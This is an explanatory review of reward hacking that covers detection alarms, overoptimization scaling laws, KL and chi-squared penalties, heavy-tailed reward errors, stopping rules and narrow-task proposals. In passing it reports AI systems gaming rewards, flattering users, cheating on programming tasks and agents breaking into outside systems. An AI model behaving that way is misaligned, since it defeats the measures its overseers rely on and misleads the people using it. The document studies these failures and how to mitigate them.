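Alarms that monitor an agent's behaviour are useful because its score may stay steady or rise while the agent exploits it. Cursor noticed that its model had become reluctant to edit when the edit rate fell. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, tested automatic alarms in simulated environments. One alarm learns which actions usually follow each other and flags an episode whose sequence of actions is unusually hard to predict. Another is triggered when the correlation between the proxy reward and the true objective drops by more than 0.5, but it requires a measure of the true objective, which most live systems lack.

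Together, the paper's detectors found 81.7 per cent of the episodes that experts had labelled as hacking, and 78.4 per cent of the episodes they flagged were real cases. These figures may be unreliable, because the paper describes its 2,156 labelled episodes as the full test set in one place and as free of hacking in another.

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when hacking is rare. Suppose a detector catches 82 per cent of hacking episodes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. If a fifth of all episodes involve hacking, four alarms in five are correct. If only one episode in 1,000 does, about one alarm in 60 is correct, and the staff who review the alarms may stop checking them. A live system therefore needs either a stricter threshold, which will miss more cases, or a quick second check before a person investigates.

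### When a held-out measure guides decisions

A measure kept out of training can still become a target. If a company releases only the versions that raise its survey ratings, it selects for whatever raises those ratings, including flattery, even though no training run uses the survey. This selection is slower than training on the survey directly because each release involves only one choice, but its effect builds up over successive releases.

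Part of the problem is luck, as in the earlier example of choosing the best of 1,000 policies by a noisy score. Testing the winner again on new users gives a fairer estimate of its rating but doesn't correct a fault in the measure, because new users who enjoy flattery will also rate it highly.

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient changed roles in a similar way. In the Lunar Lander study, people used it as a guide, and the landing rate provided a separate check. Muslimani and colleagues then trained reward models to maximise a smoothed version of it. They prove that, with error-free labels and as the smoothing disappears, the best rewards are exactly those that rank every labelled pair as the person did. These rewards all get a perfect score, including any that would go badly wrong outside those pairs. Distinguishing between them requires new pairs or a different measure.

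A team can slow this process by reserving one measure for occasional audits and not using it to choose between versions. If an audit finds a fault and the team changes the reward in response, the next audit should use new cases and, where possible, a different method. Expert review of a few hundred randomly chosen sessions works well for these audits, partly because it is too expensive to repeat for every release.

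## What limits the harm when the reward stays imperfect?

Even good tests leave some faults in a reward undetected, but designers can still limit the harm. The simplest way is to stop training before the agent exploits those faults, which requires some idea of when a higher proxy reward stops bringing real improvement.

### How the true score rises and then falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured this turning point for language models in 2022. Human ratings at every stage of training would have cost too much, so the OpenAI researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its "gold" score as the truth. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its comparisons of 100,000 pairs of answers, then optimised language models against these proxies. Both scores rose at first, but as training continued, the gold score peaked and fell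 while the proxy score kept rising.

The researchers measured how far each policy π had moved from its starting point π₀ by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

It is zero when the policies are identical, and it grows as the new policy favours answers *y* that the old one seldom gave. Picking the best of *n* answers by proxy score gives a divergence of log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or 1.4 for ten answers and 5.9 for 1,000. With *d* as the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

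$$R_{\text{best of } n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The coefficient *a* describes the early gain, and *b* describes how quickly the damage builds up. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.2, for example, the best of ten answers has a gold score of 0.90, the best of 1,000 has 1.25, and the best of 60,000 has 1.16. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

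Larger proxy reward models and more training data raised the peak gold score, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-*n* selection to reach its peak, so an amount of divergence that is safe for one method can be wrong for the other. Independent, normally distributed errors could not explain the fall after the peak, because the gold score would then have kept rising with the proxy. The researchers attributed the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. Their experiment does not account for the fact that real raters can prefer the wrong answer.

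Some newer methods train a language model directly on people's choices, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits these methods. Correcting for answer length did not fix the decline and may have made it worse.

The 2022 experiments gave no clear rule for how much divergence a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

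$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the divergence allowed. Once *K* passes about log *M*, more divergence brings no further real gain and risks over-optimisation. Ten times as much data therefore justifies an increase of only about 2.3 in *K*.

In the tests, which used a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people, the peak score grew very slowly as the data increased from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, much as the formula predicts. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well as the square root of a logarithm, so the results support slow growth more firmly than the exact formula.

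### When to stop

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the same rise and fall in small simulated worlds, such as grids and random networks of states. They varied the environment, the discount factor and the distance between the proxy and the true reward. In 19.3 per cent of their experiments, the true return rose and then dropped as they optimised the proxy harder.

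The explanation uses the visit counts from the hackability proof. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, and together these points fill a solid with flat faces. Each reward has a direction in which its return rises fastest. Training on the proxy moves the policy roughly in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face, and then along the face. If the proxy's direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's, the movement before the first face raises both returns. Later turns take the path further from the proxy's direction, and the true return falls once the path is more than 90 degrees from the true reward's direction.

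Suppose the designers believe that the two directions differ by at most an angle θ. Karwowski and colleagues' rule is to stop at policy π<sub>i</sub> as soon as the next step would satisfy

$$\frac{J_1(\pi_{i+1}) - J_1(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1} - \eta_i \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_1 \rVert$$

The left side is the proxy return gained per unit of change in the visit counts η. On the right, ‖*R*₁‖ is the size of the proxy reward, leaving out any part that cannot affect how it ranks policies. If θ is 30 degrees, training stops when the gain per unit falls below half the steepest possible gain, which means the path has turned more than 60 degrees away from the proxy. If the true reward lies 30 degrees from the proxy on the side opposite the path, it is more than 90 degrees from the path, so continuing would lower the true return.

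The rule prevented the drop in every experiment, but it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It stops as soon as any reward within the angle θ could start to fall, even if the true reward would have kept rising. Fewer than one experiment in five had a drop to prevent, so this is a large loss to accept unless a drop would be dangerous.

The guarantee also depends on how well the designers estimate the angle θ. Overestimating it only makes them stop training too soon, but if they underestimate it, the result can be as bad as training without the stopping rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgements of the true reward. In a large environment, the designers would also have to estimate the visit counts from sample runs, which can take a lot of computation and be imprecise.

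### Staying close to a reference policy

Developers of language models usually subtract a penalty for divergence instead of calculating when to stop. OpenAI used one for InstructGPT, so this remedy has reached a deployed product. Training then maximises

$$J_1(\pi) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where π₀ is the reference policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. In OpenAI's 2022 experiments, the penalty worked much like early stopping. It raised the proxy score at a given divergence, but it didn't measurably improve the gold score. The researchers warned that this result might be sensitive to the training settings.

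*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) explains when staying close to a reference policy should help. By its definition, a proxy must have a positive correlation ρ with the true reward across the states and actions the reference policy visits, and reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a lower true return than the reference policy's. Average speed is such a proxy in the traffic simulation of Pan and colleagues, because it correlates with short journeys when cars drive normally but not when they stop on the slip road.

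This definition is less strict than the one Skalse and colleagues use. The proxy can be badly wrong in states the reference policy never visits, and a mediocre result doesn't count as hacking if it is still better than the reference policy's.

The definition leads to a guarantee. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the reference policy. The proxy then equals ρ times the true reward plus an error with a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²). A new policy can increase its average error only by changing how often it visits each state and action. The increase is at most √(1 − ρ²) times the square root of the chi-squared divergence:

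$$\chi^2(\mu \,\|\, \mu_0) = \sum_{s,a} \mu_0(s,a)\left(\frac{\mu(s,a)}{\mu_0(s,a)} - 1\right)^2$$

Here μ and μ₀ are the visit counts of the new policy and the reference policy, scaled to add up to one. Any proxy gain above that limit must come from the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore maximise

$$J_1(\pi) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu \,\|\, \mu_0)}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$$

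where σ is the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy. Suppose ρ is 0.8, χ² is 1 and the proxy return rises by 0.9 standard deviations. Errors can explain at most 0.6 of that. The remaining 0.3 is 0.8 times the true gain, so the true return must have risen by at least 0.375.

This penalty compares the states that the policies reach, whereas the usual penalty for language models compares action probabilities. The difference matters when one action has lasting effects. Suppose a robot's reference policy turns left at the first door 1 per cent of the time, and the new policy always turns left. If the two policies act identically for the next 99 steps, the KL divergence between their actions averages only 0.05 per step. But the new policy spends almost all its time in rooms where the reference policy spends 1 per cent of its time, so the χ² divergence between the states they reach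 is about 99. The difference matters less for a single written answer, because the state is the text so far.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in simulations of traffic, pandemic policy and blood glucose control, and on a language model. In all of them, a penalty based on visited states gave a better true return than one based on action probabilities. In some environments, they struggled to find a strength for the action penalty that prevented hacking and still allowed much improvement. The chi-squared version was also less sensitive to its strength than the KL version.

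In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) tighten the guarantee. As in inverse reward design, their agent plans for the worst reward that fits the evidence. Here, a reward fits if it has the assumed correlation with the proxy. In the numerical example, their formula raises the guaranteed gain from 0.375 to 0.46. Across five simulated environments, their policies had better worst-case returns than those of Laidlaw and colleagues, and competitive true returns.

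Both methods need a value for ρ, which nobody knows when the true reward is hidden. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen value ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. They point out that Laidlaw and colleagues had chosen theirs by checking the true reward, which is impossible in practice.

A reference policy also limits what the agent can discover. This matters little when a language model already writes sensibly and needs only small improvements. But Gran Turismo Sophy would have struggled to beat champions if it had been required to stay close to ordinary driving.

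### When rare errors are enormous

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) raised the main objection to KL penalties. If the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning huge errors are more common than under a bell curve, a policy can diverge little from the reference policy and still earn a very high proxy reward without any real improvement.

Suppose a reward model scores one in a trillion of the reference policy's answers a million points too high and is otherwise accurate. A new policy gives such answers once in 1,000 times and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. Its average score rises by about 1,000 points, yet its KL divergence from the reference policy is only about 0.02. If the overrated answers are of ordinary quality, the true reward stays the same. If the errors had followed a bell curve with the same standard deviation (one point), a policy at that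 divergence could have gained at most about 0.2 points from them.

KL divergence is so low here because it uses the logarithm of how much more common an answer has become. The chi-squared divergence uses the ratio itself and is about a million in this example. Its square root is 1,000, so a penalty of one point per unit of the square root would cancel the whole gain.

That reply works only if the errors have a finite standard deviation under the reference policy and the developers can estimate χ² well. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate it with a network trained on samples from both policies. Those samples may never include an answer that the reference policy gives once in a trillion times. Liu and colleagues found that the original method still visited states that the reference policy rarely or never reached, because its network was trained too little. Longer training reduced the problem. In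 two other environments the network's estimates stayed small, but Liu and colleagues could not rule out that it had missed rare events.

Another reply is to cap the reward. If no answer can be overrated by more than 10 points, the policy in the example gains only about 0.01. Aouad and colleagues' formula does not resolve the objection because it assumes the true rewards follow a bell curve.

The objection shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. An ordinary training run would almost never sample a one-in-a-trillion answer, though a series of smaller errors could lead it to one. Developers should therefore check the highest individual scores during training as well as the average. In the example, one answer in 1,000 would have an absurd score.

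### Constraints, caps and doubtful rewards

Other remedies deal with narrower failures, and each has its own cost:

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Failure it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | Enough reward can outweigh a penalty | Harm that no constraint mentions | Reward lost by staying within the limit |
| Capped reward | Extreme scores dominate training | Errors below the cap | No incentive to improve beyond the cap |
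| Several reward models | The agent exploits one model's quirks | Errors that all the models share | More models to train and run |
| Discount for uncertainty | The agent trusts rewards in unfamiliar situations | Confident mistakes | Slower learning of good but unfamiliar behaviour |

A hard constraint sets a limit on harm instead of deducting points for it. In the earlier driving example, enough progress could make up for the risk of a crash penalty. If the crash rate were constrained, no amount of progress could justify exceeding the limit. Designers also have to state a crash rate they would defend, which is easier to judge than a number of points.

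The BCOOLER trials are the best sign that constraints can work on real equipment, since the agent saved energy while treating comfort as a constraint. The trials did not compare constraints with weighted penalties, so they don't show which would have saved more. Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints only move the difficulty from designing the reward to designing the constraints. An agent can also exploit the reward while obeying every constraint.

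Caps suit tasks in which more of the measured quantity eventually stops being useful. Kuaishou's OneRec-V2 uses a capped reward in a live product, where a video in the top quarter for playing time counts as +1 however long the person watched. Watch time on the main app still rose, so the cap did not prevent improvement. The company didn't test the same reward without a cap, so the cap's effect on reward hacking is unknown. A cap would not have been enough for the CoastRunners boat, which could have reached any reasonable maximum by circling.

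Developers can score each answer with several reward models, called an ensemble, and use the lowest score or reduce the score when the models disagree. Suppose three models give a padded answer 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, and a concise one 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. The padded answer has the higher average, but the concise one has the higher minimum, so it wins under the lowest-score rule. The ensemble fails if all three models learned from raters who liked padding. In Liu and colleagues' language-model test, an ensemble improved only slightly on the reference policy's true return and had a lower worst-case return than their own method. They suggest combining the two methods, using the ensemble to supply a better proxy.

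In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) reduces the weight of a reward when the agent's own value estimates disagree or when human annotators do. Singha reports up to 93.6 per cent fewer hacking incidents than other methods in simulated grids, and competitive performance when the reward was correct. Singha also tested the method on simulated walking and hopping robots.

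The annotators were simulated too, and the method assumes that larger errors come with greater uncertainty. That assumption fails for the robot in the shower, because its broken sensor gives the maximum reward every time. The robot's estimates will agree more closely the more often it returns. The 93.6 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to how the method would handle a consistent fault in a deployed system.

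### The case for narrower tasks

In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, the economist and Nobel laureate Acemoglu (2026) recommends that companies use simpler measures that are harder to game and confine models to clearly defined fields. He suspects that each round of retraining a general model to score well on specific tasks can distort its behaviour elsewhere in ways that are hard to foresee. In a version of the same article in The Korea Times, *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (2026), he gives the example of a model optimised and used only for legal work, where optimising for legal-task metrics shouldn't cause wider problems.

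Acemoglu accepts that nobody can be sure his diagnosis is right. Anthropic's 2025 experiment gives it some support, because learning to cheat on programming tasks led to other misconduct. The UK AI Security Institute's results were less consistent, which counts against treating the diagnosis as a general rule.

His case for simpler measures is weaker. A simple measure is easier to inspect, but it usually leaves more out. Clicks, average speed and the CoastRunners score are all simple, and all proved easy to exploit. YouTube reduced its clickbait problem by adding surveys and predicted satisfaction to its measures, which made them more complicated.

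The case for narrow tasks is stronger, provided the system's access is also narrow, as BCOOLER's was. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face also had a well-defined task with a clear score, but they could reach outside systems. In Thaman's benchmark, restricting the agents' access prevented most exploits and barely reduced the number of tasks they completed.

Restricting a model to a narrow task costs more, because a legal model cannot help with a client's spreadsheet and a company that wants both has to build and maintain two systems. Acemoglu considers it more realistic to build specialised applications that use only some of a general model's abilities. That would be cheaper, but the legal application could inherit any bad behaviour the general model had already learned from its other training.
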